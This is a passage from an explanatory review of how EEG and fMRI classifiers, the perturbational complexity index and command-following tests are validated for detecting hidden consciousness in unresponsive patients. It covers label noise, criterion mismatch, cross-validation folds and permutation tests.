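The cross-validated figure is an average over 36 combinations of electrode number and recording length, with AUROCs ranging from 0.72 to 0.77. No patient belonged to more than one cohort, so DOC-Forest could not have scored better by recognising individual patients. Few classifiers in this field have passed a test on a separate cohort. Adama and Bogdan found that 25 of the 30 studies they reviewed lacked adequate validation on outside data.

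Engemann and colleagues suggest that the AUROC may have been higher in Liège because the recordings or the diagnoses were better there. The rule for independent errors from the tuberculosis case shows how much the diagnoses could affect it. If 17% of the vegetative labels were wrong in Paris and 6% in Liège, and all the minimally conscious labels were right, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.75 in Paris and 0.78 in Liège. The difference could also be chance, because the intervals in the table overlap so much.

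### What the label-noise simulation covers

Engemann and colleagues also tested how well DOC-Forest tolerates wrong diagnoses. They switched the labels of randomly chosen Paris patients, trained the classifier on the altered labels, and tested it on data from Liège. They varied the share of switched labels from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, with 50 random draws at each step. The AUROC fell slowly at first, and they reported stable performance with up to 20% of the labels switched and reasonable performance with up to 30%. Since they expected 6% to 17% of the real labels to be wrong, they concluded that DOC-Forest is relatively robust to noise in the diagnoses.

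The simulation corrupted only the training labels, not the Liège labels used to score the classifier. The result therefore shows that DOC-Forest can learn from partly wrong diagnoses, but not that its reported AUROC would be accurate if the Liège diagnoses were partly wrong. By the same rule as before, switching a random 20% of the Liège labels would lower the same classifier's AUROC from 0.78 to about 0.64.

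The researchers also switched labels at random, so these errors were unrelated to the patient's EEG or injuries, and training on many examples averages out much of this kind of noise. Real errors are likely to follow a pattern. Clinicians probably misdiagnose minimally conscious patients as vegetative more often than the reverse, and the errors affect patients with particular injuries. The simulation also started from the original diagnoses, so any systematic errors in them were present even when the researchers switched no labels.

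A harder test would switch the labels of selected patients, for example from minimally conscious to vegetative for those with the weakest movements. If the AUROC fell sharply on patients whose labels were unchanged, it would suggest DOC-Forest is vulnerable to the kind of error that bedside examination produces.

### Hidden consciousness and the ability to move

Systematic errors in the labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are conscious, but only 45 of them can show it at the bedside. Clinicians then label 45 patients minimally conscious and 55 vegetative, including the 15 whose consciousness is hidden. Suppose also that one detector responds to consciousness, while the other responds to EEG signs of being able to respond at the bedside, such as signs of intact movement control.

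| Detector | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detects consciousness perfectly | 100% | 85% |
| Detects the ability to respond perfectly | 85% | 100% |
| Detects consciousness, right 80% of the time | 80% | 71% |
| Detects the ability to respond, right 80% of the time | 71% | 80% |

The perfect consciousness detector loses 15 points because each patient it finds with hidden consciousness counts as a false alarm under the bedside labels. The other detector misses all 15 of these patients and gets a perfect score. This problem, called criterion mismatch, gets worse with training, because a classifier trained to match the labels will move towards detecting the ability to respond wherever that differs from consciousness.

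Several of Engemann and colleagues' results bear on whether DOC-Forest detects the ability to think or the ability to move. It classified 62 of 66 healthy volunteers as minimally conscious, the more conscious of its two categories. But healthy people can both think and move, so a detector of either ability would produce this result. The Liège group included two patients with a vegetative diagnosis who had shown signs of awareness by responding to instructions in a brain scanner. DOC-Forest classified both as minimally conscious, which is probably correct, although both results count as errors against the bedside diagnoses. However, two patients are too few to rule out luck. If DOC-Forest called 40% of all vegetative patients minimally conscious, regardless of whether they were aware, it would have a 16% chance of getting both right.

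People with locked-in syndrome would provide a better test because they are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Engemann and colleagues mention one such patient from earlier work, whose EEG resembled that of healthy people at rest. Testing a larger group would show whether a classifier trained on bedside labels recognises consciousness without movement. However, many people with locked-in syndrome have less brain damage than patients in a vegetative state, which would make them easier to classify.

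Other current projects still rely on behaviour. Zhou and colleagues plan to correct CRS-R scores with a program that combines EEG with clinical information, and compare the results with scores agreed by three experts. The experts will review videos, nursing notes and sedation records, which should remove many careless errors. But they will still score visible responses, and the study excludes completely paralysed patients, whose movement scores would be impossible to interpret. Duan and colleagues recommend describing EEG measures as correlates of the CRS-R, not as direct measures of consciousness, which fits what these comparisons can support.

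### Keeping only the patients whose scans agree

Chen and colleagues tried to remove doubtful labels before training. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, instead of EEG. Their data came from 58 patients labelled vegetative, 30 patients labelled minimally conscious and 20 healthy volunteers. Each patient's label came from a single CRS-R examination on the day of the scan.

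The procedure started with the 13 vegetative patients whose CRS-R scores were 5 or lower, because the researchers considered these diagnoses the most reliable. It then had four steps.

1. Compare the selected patients with the healthy volunteers, and find the pairs of brain regions whose activity is less closely linked in the patients and the pairs whose activity is more closely linked.
2. Give every person two scores, one for the average strength of each set of links, and plot everyone on a graph.
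3. Draw an ellipse that should contain about 90% of patients like those selected. Add any other vegetative patients who fall inside it, and drop any selected patients who fall outside.
4. Repeat until the selection stops changing, then adjust borderline cases by hand to separate the groups more clearly.

The researchers kept only the vegetative patients who fell inside the final ellipse and the minimally conscious patients who fell outside it. This left 31 of the 58 vegetative patients and 23 of the 30 minimally conscious ones, whom they call representative. They then trained a classifier on the same type of scores from half of each group and tested it on the other half.

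| Patients compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All vegetative and all minimally conscious | 64.3% |
| Representative vegetative and representative minimally conscious | 90.2% |
| Excluded vegetative and representative minimally conscious | 50.9% |

For comparison, calling all 88 patients vegetative would have been right for 66% of them.

Much of the rise to 90.2% follows from the selection. Suppose a brain measure is unrelated to consciousness, so that half of the patients in each group score high on it and half score low. If researchers keep only the low-scoring vegetative patients and the high-scoring minimally conscious ones as representative, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly. It would be no better than chance on the full set of patients, or at separating the excluded vegetative patients from the representative minimally conscious ones, since both of those groups score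 high. A useless measure could therefore produce the pattern in Chen and colleagues' table. Splitting the representative patients into training and test halves does not help, because the selection had already removed the difficult cases from both.

As a further check, Chen and colleagues examined links within the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active together at rest. In the representative patients, these links differed between the two diagnoses much as earlier studies had reported. The excluded patients did not show this difference. But the researchers measured these links in the same scans they had used to select the patients, so this is not independent confirmation.

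Duan and colleagues' study of 15 patients has a related problem. They used all the patients to choose 26 of 136 EEG features before testing classifiers by leaving out one patient at a time, so each left-out patient had already influenced which features the classifier used. The researchers present this analysis as exploratory, and they also tested each feature on its own, without this selection.

Chen and colleagues think that most of the excluded patients were probably misdiagnosed. This is plausible for some, especially since each was examined only once. But the researchers had no later examinations or other tests to show whether the scan or the diagnosis was wrong. They acknowledge this, describing the representative patients as "high-consistency algorithmic samples" rather than cases with a verified diagnosis.

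The method could still be useful for cleaning training data. Researchers could test this by training one classifier on the representative patients and another on all patients, then comparing them on new patients without excluding anyone. The excluded patients matter most in practice, because a doctor would want a second opinion on a patient diagnosed as vegetative whose brain scan looks minimally conscious.

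### Validation against later recovery

Researchers can wait to see who recovers and use that as the reference instead of the current diagnosis. Of the 30 studies that Adama and Bogdan reviewed, 12 used a later outcome, such as waking from a coma or regaining abilities, and 18 used the current behavioural classification. Only 2 of those 18 also checked their results against later outcomes.

Adama and Bogdan consider the 12 studies stronger evidence, because a later outcome does not contain the errors of the original examination. A classifier could not predict that outcome well by copying those errors. In one of the studies, Aellen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse patients' EEG responses to sounds on their first day in a coma after cardiac arrest. The network predicted outcome three months later with an AUROC of about 0.70, and 81% to 83% of the patients it predicted would wake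 did so.

However, predicting recovery is different from detecting consciousness. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with a vegetative diagnosis are conscious when tested, and that half of them recover, compared with a quarter of the other 80. Then 30 patients recover, only 10 of whom were conscious when tested. Measured against recovery, a perfect detector of consciousness would have a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 86% and an AUROC of 0.60. A program that estimated the severity of the injury might score much higher without detecting consciousness.

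A patient's condition can also improve or worsen. Górska, Rupp and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli*, tested a version of a brain-complexity index on 24 patients and listed later CRS-R results for 16 of them. One of the seven patients first diagnosed as vegetative was later diagnosed as minimally conscious, and three of the nine first diagnosed as minimally conscious or better were later diagnosed as vegetative. One of these three fell from 16 points to 5 in less than a year. A different later diagnosis does not show that the earlier one was wrong, because the patient's condition may have changed.

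Recovery also depends on behaviour and treatment. A patient who becomes fully aware but remains paralysed may count as not having recovered, so using recovery as the reference can reintroduce the original criterion mismatch. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a vegetative diagnosis, some who might have recovered will die. A detector that only reproduces the diagnosis will then seem to have predicted their deaths. Studies are also hard to compare because they measured awakening, survival or regained abilities after 3, 6 or 12 months.

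Adama and Bogdan recommend testing predictions against both the current diagnosis and later recovery, to find out what a detector adds to the bedside examination. Researchers could follow only patients with a vegetative diagnosis and compare the recovery rate of those the detector classifies as conscious with that of the rest. In the example above, if the detector were perfect, 50% of the first group would recover and 25% of the second. Copying the diagnosis could not produce such a difference, because every patient has the same diagnosis. Differences in the severity of injury still could, so researchers would need to compare patients of similar age, with similar injuries and a similar time since the injury. They would also need to keep the detector's results from the doctors who decide on treatment.

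## A brain-complexity index calibrated on people who can report

A detector trained on bedside diagnoses also learns their mistakes. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, avoided this by setting their detector's cut-off on people who could say whether they had been conscious, before applying it to patients who could not. The detector, the *perturbational complexity index*, measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. The patient does not have to move, hear or understand anything.

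*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues) introduced the index. It draws on the theory that consciousness requires a brain whose parts influence one another without all doing the same thing. A pulse to such a brain should set off a response that spreads widely and varies across regions and over time.

### From magnetic pulse to index

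Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in Moscow and describe it in detail in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index*.

1. **Stimulate the brain.** A coil against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse to an undamaged part of the cortex about every two seconds, while 60 electrodes record the EEG. Earplugs play noise to mask the coil's click, which would otherwise cause a response of its own.
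2. **Locate the response.** Analysts remove interference from eye movements and muscles, then estimate the electrical current at many points on the cortex.
3. **Draw a binary map.** Each row of the map is a point on the cortex and each column a moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse. An entry is 1 if the current differs from its level before the pulse by more than chance would explain, and 0 otherwise.
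4. **Compress the map.** An algorithm called Lempel-Ziv counts how many distinct pieces it needs to rebuild the map.
5. **Normalise the count.** Analysts adjust the number of pieces for the size of the map and the share of 1s in it.

The compression algorithm reads a sequence from left to right and ends a piece as soon as it reaches a digit that keeps the piece from being a copy of earlier digits. It cuts 0000000011111111 into three pieces (0, 00000001, 1111111), but 0110100011100101 into seven (0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0010, 1). Both sequences contain eight 0s and eight 1s, so the difference comes entirely from their order.

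The normalised index is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), with H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where c is the number of pieces, L the number of entries in the map and p the share of 1s. On a large map, the index is close to 1 if the 1s are scattered at random and close to 0 if they form a simple pattern. Without H, a map with more 1s could look more complex merely because it had more room for variety. If H is 0.08 or less, only about 1% of the entries are 1s, which chance alone could produce, so the analysts set the index to 0.

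A low value can therefore mean that the response stayed near the coil or spread as one slow wave that looked much the same everywhere. When they can, researchers stimulate several sites and keep the highest value.

### Setting the cut-off where the labels are good

Casarotto and colleagues' benchmark included 150 people, of whom 102 were healthy and 48 had brain injuries but were awake and able to communicate. Some were tested in more than one state, and the reference labels came from the participants' own reports.

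| State during the test | Able to respond | Report | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Yes | Immediate | Conscious |
| Dreaming | No | Described a dream on waking | Conscious |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | No | Described experiences afterwards | Conscious |
| Non-REM sleep | No | Nothing to report on waking | Unconscious |
| Propofol, midazolam or xenon anaesthesia | No | Nothing to report afterwards | Unconscious |

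The dreamers and the people on ketamine matter most because they were conscious but unresponsive. A detector of the ability to respond can match bedside labels perfectly, but it would have classified these people as unconscious. The index classified them correctly, and a cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions with 100% sensitivity and specificity.

The researchers then applied the same cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate.

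| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Above the cut-off | At or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 38 | 36 (94.7%) | 2 |
| Vegetative | 43 | 9 (21%) | 34 |

If the index were scored against the bedside diagnoses in the usual way, it would have a specificity of 79% and an accuracy of 86%, and the nine vegetative patients above the cut-off would all count as errors. The benchmark from people who can report instead gives a reason to doubt those nine diagnoses. Greenberg and Jekel's method for tuberculosis tests follows similar logic, since it estimates each error rate in the population where the relevant labels are most reliable. Researchers also follow similar logic when they train probes of language models on statements whose truth nobody disputes.

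### How much a perfect score proves

A detector that makes no mistakes on n people may still make some on others. If its true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors among n independent people is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect result would therefore be surprising only if the true error rate were above about 3/n.

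| People tested without an error | Exact upper limit on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The limit of 2% for all 150 people is too low, because the false-positive rate depends only on those tested while unconscious and the false-negative rate only on those tested while conscious. Several recordings from one person still count as one person, for the same reason that a bootstrap of sleep data should resample people and not epochs.

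Casarotto and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same people they tested it on, which usually makes a detector look more accurate than it is. The effect is small when researchers choose only a single number. To land above the cut-off, a new unconscious person would have to score higher than all n unconscious people in the benchmark, and the chance of that is at most 1/(n + 1) if the new person comes from the same population. The 3/n limit still holds for the same reason. The risk would be greater if researchers had tried many versions of the index on the benchmark and kept the best one.

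The cut-off was chosen without data from the 38 minimally conscious patients, so their results provided a check on it. The index missed 2 of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 18%. This checked only sensitivity, and no comparable group was available to check specificity, because a vegetative diagnosis does not establish that a patient is unconscious.

### When reports fail

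Reports are better labels than bedside behaviour, but they can be wrong too. People woken from non-REM sleep describe a dreamlike experience about half the time, and those who report nothing may have dreamt and forgotten. Midazolam is known to prevent people from forming memories, so someone who reports nothing afterwards may have been conscious. Casarotto and colleagues therefore treat the reports as a provisional gold standard.

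The perfect separation is evidence about these errors. Suppose 30 people reported no experience, and each had a 10% chance of having had one and forgotten it. A perfect detector of consciousness would put about three of them above the cut-off on average, and would put none there only 4% of the time. So either forgotten experiences were rare in the benchmark, or the index makes the same errors as the reports.

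The index and the reports could share errors, because deep sleep and anaesthesia might simplify the brain's response and also block memory. The index would then separate experiences that people can remember from those they cannot, and their reports would not reveal the error. The benchmark also compares states that differ in many ways besides consciousness. A harder test would compare people who had been dreaming with people who had not, all woken from the same stage of sleep.

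### From healthy brains to injured ones

Applying the cut-off to patients assumes that a value of the index means the same in an injured brain as in a healthy, sleeping or anaesthetised one. This *transfer assumption* is well supported for conscious people. All 48 communicating people with brain injuries scored above the cut-off, as did nearly all the minimally conscious patients, so injury does not usually bring a conscious brain's score below the cut-off.

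There is much less evidence that an unconscious injured brain gives a low index value. The unconscious people in the benchmark were asleep or under anaesthesia, and both conditions are temporary and affect the whole brain. An injury may destroy some regions and spare others. A spared region could conceivably produce a complex response even if damage elsewhere had ended consciousness. Researchers cannot easily test for this because they would need injured patients who were known to be unconscious, and they used a benchmark because they lacked such labels.

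Technical problems can also affect patients more than healthy volunteers. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that stimulating a severely damaged area may produce no EEG response. The review is by an international group of experts that includes several developers of the index. They consider a navigation system essential for patients with brain lesions, so that the operator can see which tissue the pulse will reach. An absent response may therefore reflect the choice of site rather than the patient's state. This matters for the 2016 results because 13 of the 43 vegetative patients had no measurable response at any site.

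The review also describes muscle activity triggered by the pulse as particularly difficult to remove from the recording. Any that remained could in principle make the response look more varied than it was. Taking the highest value from several sites, like taking the best of several bedside examinations, misses fewer conscious patients but produces more false positives.

Researchers extend the assumption further when they test new kinds of patients. The case report *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes using the index on a critically ill patient soon after a brain injury, whereas earlier studies had tested patients at later stages of recovery.

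### The Moscow replication

Sinitsyn and colleagues tested 24 patients with the cut-off already fixed at 0.31. The reference was the best diagnosis from five CRS-R examinations over two or three days, and the analysts did not know the diagnoses. The patients were new, but the replication was not fully independent of the original team, because Casarotto and Comanducci co-wrote it and Casarotto was one of the two analysts who calculated the index.

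| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Above the cut-off | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered beyond minimally conscious | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Minimally conscious | 12 | 11 (92%) | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| Vegetative | 11 | 4 (36%) | 0.20 to 0.56 |

Any cut-off from 0.27 to 0.32 would have classified all 24 patients the same way. The vegetative patients fell into two groups, seven scoring between 0.20 and 0.26 and four between 0.45 and 0.56, so a slightly higher cut-off would not have excluded those four.

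The researchers could stimulate only one site in half of the patients, because of brain damage or because the patients became tired or restless. In the 2016 study, about 71% had three or more sites stimulated. The one minimally conscious patient whom the index missed was stimulated at a single site, and a second site might have given a higher value. Testing several sites does not explain all the high scores among vegetative patients, since two of the four who scored high were also stimulated at only one site.

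Across both studies, the index detected 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients. Both minimally conscious patients whose resting EEG was severely abnormal, and so hard to interpret, scored above the cut-off.

### Hidden consciousness or false positives

The nine vegetative patients with a high index in the 2016 study may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them. Casarotto and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they claim only that these patients may retain a *capacity* for consciousness, which is weaker than saying that they were conscious during the test. Sinitsyn and colleagues call the first explanation more parsimonious for their own four cases, arguing that high values have always accompanied consciousness. But that evidence comes from people whose consciousness could be confirmed, so it supports the conclusion only if the transfer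 assumption holds.

The benchmark's sampling error alone is unlikely to explain nine false positives. Even if the benchmark had included only 30 unconscious people, the 3/n rule would put the false-positive rate at 10% or less, or at most about four of 43 patients. Nine false positives would probably mean that the index behaves differently in injured brains.

The table uses the prevalence correction from the tuberculosis case to show how much the corrected prevalence depends on the index's specificity in injured brains, which is unknown. It assumes that the index finds 94.7% of patients with hidden consciousness, as it did with minimally conscious patients.

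| Specificity in injured brains | Of the nine, truly conscious | Of the nine, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 95% | 7 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 4 |
| 85% | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 8 |

A specificity of 80% would still look respectable for a medical test, yet it would make nearly all of the nine false positives.

The CRS-R scores don't help us choose between the two explanations. In Moscow, the vegetative patients with a high index did not have significantly different total scores from the others. Sinitsyn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the index provides information that behaviour does not. But the scores could also be similar if a high index had nothing to do with consciousness.

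Follow-up gives somewhat more support to hidden consciousness. According to Sinitsyn and colleagues, 6 of the 8 high-index vegetative patients with a known outcome in the 2016 study later became minimally conscious. In that study, high-index patients were also more likely to recover than other vegetative patients. In the Moscow study, 1 of 3 high-index patients had become minimally conscious after six months. The combined rate is 7 of 11, or 64% (95% interval about 31% to 89%). The Moscow study has no outcomes for low-index vegetative patients, so it cannot show whether the high-index group did better.

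As with the EEG classifiers, even a clear difference in recovery might reflect a less severe injury rather than consciousness at the time of the test. The Moscow patient who improved had the mildest EEG abnormalities in the vegetative group, which fits either explanation.

Sinitsyn and colleagues suggest that patients like these might benefit from brain-computer interfaces and from tests that require a mental response instead of a movement. If a patient with a high index reliably followed instructions this way, that would be strong evidence of consciousness.

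## EEG tests for covert command-following

A patient who cannot move may still be able to follow an instruction mentally. In a typical EEG test, the patient hears instructions to imagine moving a hand, alternating with instructions to rest or to imagine something else. A program then predicts from the EEG which instruction applied at each moment. If its predictions are correct more often than chance would explain, researchers conclude that the patient understood and followed the instructions. They call the condition *cognitive motor dissociation* when the same patient shows no sign of following commands at the bedside.

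Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, consider an EEG response to commands the most convincing evidence of hidden consciousness. Most other EEG measures depend on bedside diagnoses, which they regard as imprecise. A command-following test instead uses a statistical comparison within one patient's recording, so its value depends on whether the statistics are right.

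### What the labels record

The reference labels accurately record which instruction applied in each period, but they do not show whether the patient followed it. Suppose a patient is told 50 times to imagine a movement and 50 times to rest, and follows all the instructions to rest but only 25 of the others. A perfect detector of imagery would match all 50 rest labels but only 25 of the movement labels, so its apparent accuracy would be 75%. If the patient never imagined the movement, its apparent accuracy would be 50%.

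A negative result cannot rule out consciousness, because deafness or aphasia can stop a conscious patient from following commands, as they can in a bedside exam. Rohaut and colleagues also list pain, poor attention, lack of interest and forgetting the instruction partway through.

A program can also beat chance when the patient has not obeyed, if the EEG differs between the two kinds of period for some other reason. The brain may respond automatically to the different words in the instructions, or the patient's muscles may happen to be tenser during one set of instructions. Both would be cases of criterion mismatch.

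### The 2024 multicentre study

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 patients at six centres. Each centre tested patients with EEG, functional MRI or both, using its own tasks and analyses, and examined them at the bedside with the CRS-R.

| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Responded on EEG or MRI |
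|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The second row gives a rough estimate of sensitivity, because these patients had shown they could follow commands. The tests missed 62% of them. Bodien and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because minutes of sustained imagery demand more memory and attention than a single bedside command, and because patients' awareness fluctuates.

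There is no comparable group for estimating the false-positive rate, so the table below applies the prevalence correction from the tuberculosis case to several possible rates. It assumes that patients who can follow commands but show no visible sign of it pass the tests as often as patients who follow commands visibly.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Able to follow commands, of the 241 | False positives among the 60 |
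|---|---|---|
| 0% | 156 (65%) | 0 |
| 5% | 144 (60%) | 5 |
| 10% | 126 (52%) | 11 |
| 20% | 64 (27%) | 35 |

If false positives are rare, the study greatly undercounts hidden command-following. If the rate is 20%, most of the 60 positive results are wrong.

Bodien and colleagues argue that false positives should be rare, because patients have to keep up the task for minutes and the analyses use strict statistical thresholds. The centres had checked their methods on healthy volunteers, 70% to 100% of whom responded, but this measures only sensitivity. Other results are harder to interpret. The share of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, and agreement between EEG and MRI, measured by kappa, was only 0.02 to 0.04. About half of the patients who had both tests responded on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only one test. As with repeated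 bedside examinations, adding a second test misses fewer conscious patients but produces more false positives.

### What each fold leaves out

Researchers train and test almost all of these programs on the same recording, so they use cross-validation. They split the data into parts, or *folds*, often five or ten. They score a program on each fold after training it on the others, then average the scores. In *leave-one-out* cross-validation, each fold is a single case.

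The result depends on how the researcher forms the folds. Many command-following tests group trials into blocks, with one instruction per block. Suppose a recording has four "hand" blocks and four "toe" blocks of 15 trials each. The patient ignores every instruction, but their muscle tension settles at a different level in each block. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each trial the label of the most similar training trial.

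If the folds are random sets of trials, the training trial most similar to a test trial nearly always comes from the same block and has the same label. The classifier would then score close to 100%, even though the patient has done nothing. If each fold instead consists of a whole hand block and a whole toe block, the most similar training trial must come from another block, and it has the same label about half the time.

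| Each fold leaves out | The score estimates accuracy on |
|---|---|
| Random trials | More trials from blocks already used in training |
| Whole blocks | New blocks from the same person |
| Whole people | New people |

Leaving out people is right for a program such as DOC-Forest because doctors would use it on patients it has never seen. The same reasoning supports resampling people in a bootstrap. A command-following test usually trains a separate program for each patient, so the researcher should leave out whole blocks of that patient's trials instead.

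### The dispute over three patients

In 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 3 of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative could follow commands. Each block began with an instruction to imagine moving either the right hand or the toes whenever a tone sounded, and 15 tones followed. The researchers described each trial with 30,000 numbers, which gave the strength of four bands of brain rhythms at 25 electrodes and 300 time points. They trained a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two groups, to distinguish hand trials from toe trials. Each round of cross-validation held out one hand block and the neighbouring toe block for testing.

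Cruse and colleagues then gave their data and software to another group. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013), in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, concluded that the data contained no statistical evidence that any of the patients had done the task.

They objected mainly to the *binomial test*, which treats each trial as an independent coin toss. It gives the probability, or p-value, of getting at least as many trials right by guessing. If 72 of 120 trials are right, the p-value is about 0.02. But muscle tension and alertness change slowly, so trials in the same block resemble one another, and a classifier that gets one wrong tends to get its neighbours wrong too. If correctness has a correlation of 0.2 within blocks of 15, the formula from the sleep case reduces the 120 trials to the equivalent of 32 independent ones, and the p-value rises above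 0.10.

The webappendix to the reanalysis contains direct evidence of this problem. Six of the 16 patients had binomial p-values below 0.05, when chance alone should produce about one. In two of the six, the classifier was right on only about 40% of trials, significantly worse than guessing. A patient who obeyed the instructions would not make the classifier do worse than chance, but correlated errors produce extreme results in both directions.

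Goldfine and colleagues also found a problem with the cross-validation folds. A classifier that had learned to distinguish hand imagery from toe imagery should work on any pair of blocks. In two of the three positive patients, accuracy fell to chance or below when the hand and toe blocks were further apart, so the classifier had relied on something that neighbouring blocks had in common.

They therefore tested every possible pairing of hand and toe blocks, and replaced the binomial test with a *permutation test*:

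1. Compute the cross-validated accuracy with the real labels.
2. Relabel whole blocks at random, keeping half as hand and half as toe.
3. Repeat the training and cross-validation with the new labels.
4. Do this for every possible relabelling, or a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, that give an accuracy at least as high as the real labels do.

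Every trial keeps its block's label, so the relabelled data contain the same correlations as the real data.

| Person | Accuracy, neighbouring blocks | Binomial p-value | Accuracy, all pairs of blocks | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 61% | 0.0015 | 56% | 0.093 |
| Patient 12 | 71% | 0.0000003 | 59% | 0.065 |
| Patient 13 | 78% | 0.00000003 | 80% | 0.029 |
| Healthy volunteer 1 | 91% | below 0.00000001 | 85% | 0.002 |
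| Healthy volunteer 2 | 76% | below 0.00000001 | 75% | 0.002 |
| Healthy volunteer 3 | 65% | 0.00008 | 62% | 0.050 |

Only Patient 13's p-value stayed below 0.05. If none of the 16 patients had really responded, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one such result. No patient's result remained significant after correction for the number of patients tested.

The permutation test had little power, however. Patient 13 had four pairs of blocks, which allow only 35 distinct labellings. The real labelling gave the highest accuracy, so the p-value was 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible. A standard correction for testing 16 patients requires a p-value of about 0.003 or lower, so no patient with four pairs could have passed. Goldfine and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not settle whether any individual patient did the task.

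A separate comparison gives more reason for doubt. Imagining a movement normally weakens certain brain rhythms compared with rest. Goldfine and colleagues found this weakening in all five healthy volunteers, including two whom the classifier had missed, but in none of the 16 patients.

One of the journal's reviewers defended the binomial test. Goldfine and colleagues answered that the original study had left out whole blocks because trials within a block are correlated, but had then ignored those correlations when calculating significance. In their published reply, Cruse and colleagues pointed to a revised method, which Cruse, Chennu and colleagues had used in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2012) on a patient diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years. They asked the patient to try to move each hand, with periods of rest in between. A better method could support the claim that some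 vegetative patients follow commands, but it does not restore the evidence that the original three patients did.

### Why cross-validated scores are not coin tosses

The binomial test can mislead even when the trials are independent, because the classifiers in different folds are trained on mostly the same data. For example, suppose there are 10 task trials and 10 rest trials, and a classifier ignores the EEG and always predicts the most common label in its training data. In leave-one-out cross-validation, removing a task trial leaves 9 task and 10 rest trials, so the classifier wrongly predicts "rest". It likewise predicts "task" for every rest trial. It therefore scores 0 out of 20, which would happen about once in a million times with a fair coin.

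In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies* (2014), Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations on random data for each of several sample sizes and types of fold. The cross-validated accuracies did not follow the binomial distribution. The type of fold did not affect the permutation test. Noirhomme had also worked on the reanalysis.

They then reanalysed a different group of 16 patients, who had tried to count the word "yes" or "no" in a stream of four words. Three patients had significant results by the binomial test, each with at least 7 correct answers out of 14, when guessing would average 3.5. Only one had a significant result by the permutation test. The binomial test can also be too strict. In a study that used brain scans to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, the permutation test was significant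 and the binomial test was not.

*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports simulations in which the binomial test was either too strict or too lenient, depending on how trials were counted. When each block counted as one independent trial, the test found nothing significant in 1,000 random datasets, although about 50 should have passed by chance. When each block was tested several times, paired with different blocks, and every test counted as a new independent trial, the binomial test greatly overstated significance.

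A permutation test gives a valid p-value, but it does not make an accuracy estimate from a small sample more precise. The table shows how much the measured accuracy of a detector with a true accuracy of 70% would vary by chance, even if every test case were independent.

| Test cases | Range containing about 95% of results |
|---|---|
| 14 | 46% to 94% |
| 30 | 54% to 86% |
| 100 | 61% to 79% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

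Correlated trials widen these ranges.

### Choosing settings inside each fold

Researchers must also choose electrodes, frequencies, time windows and the type of classifier. If they try many combinations and report the highest cross-validated accuracy, that figure will be too high. With 100 independent trials of noise and 20 unrelated combinations, each combination averages 50% accuracy, but the best of the 20 averages about 59%. The chance that at least one passes a valid test at the 5% level is 64%.

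*Nested cross-validation* avoids this by adding an inner round of cross-validation. The researcher sets one fold aside and uses cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the best settings. They then train a classifier with those settings and score it on the fold set aside. They repeat the whole process for each fold, and the chosen settings may differ between folds. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, compared this procedure with the simpler approach of reporting the best setting's score, using random data with no difference between the classes.

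Any step that uses the labels belongs inside the folds, including the choice of features, which Duan and colleagues made beforehand.

The same rule applies to permutation tests, which are fair only if the researcher repeats the whole search for settings on every shuffle of the labels. If the researcher searches 20 settings with the real labels but uses only the winning setting on the shuffled labels, the test compares the best of 20 attempts with a single attempt.

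### Recordings without commands

A more direct way to measure false positives is to run a complete analysis on patients who heard no commands, which other researchers had proposed and called a "ghost response check". *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) reports the results of this check on ten published analyses.

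The researchers took ordinary hospital EEG recordings from 974 patients and overlaid each analysis's schedule of commands on them. Nobody had given the commands, so the labels are shams and every positive result is false. After finalizing all their rules, the researchers repeated the test on 730 new patients and on 544 people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Not every recording was suitable for every analysis.

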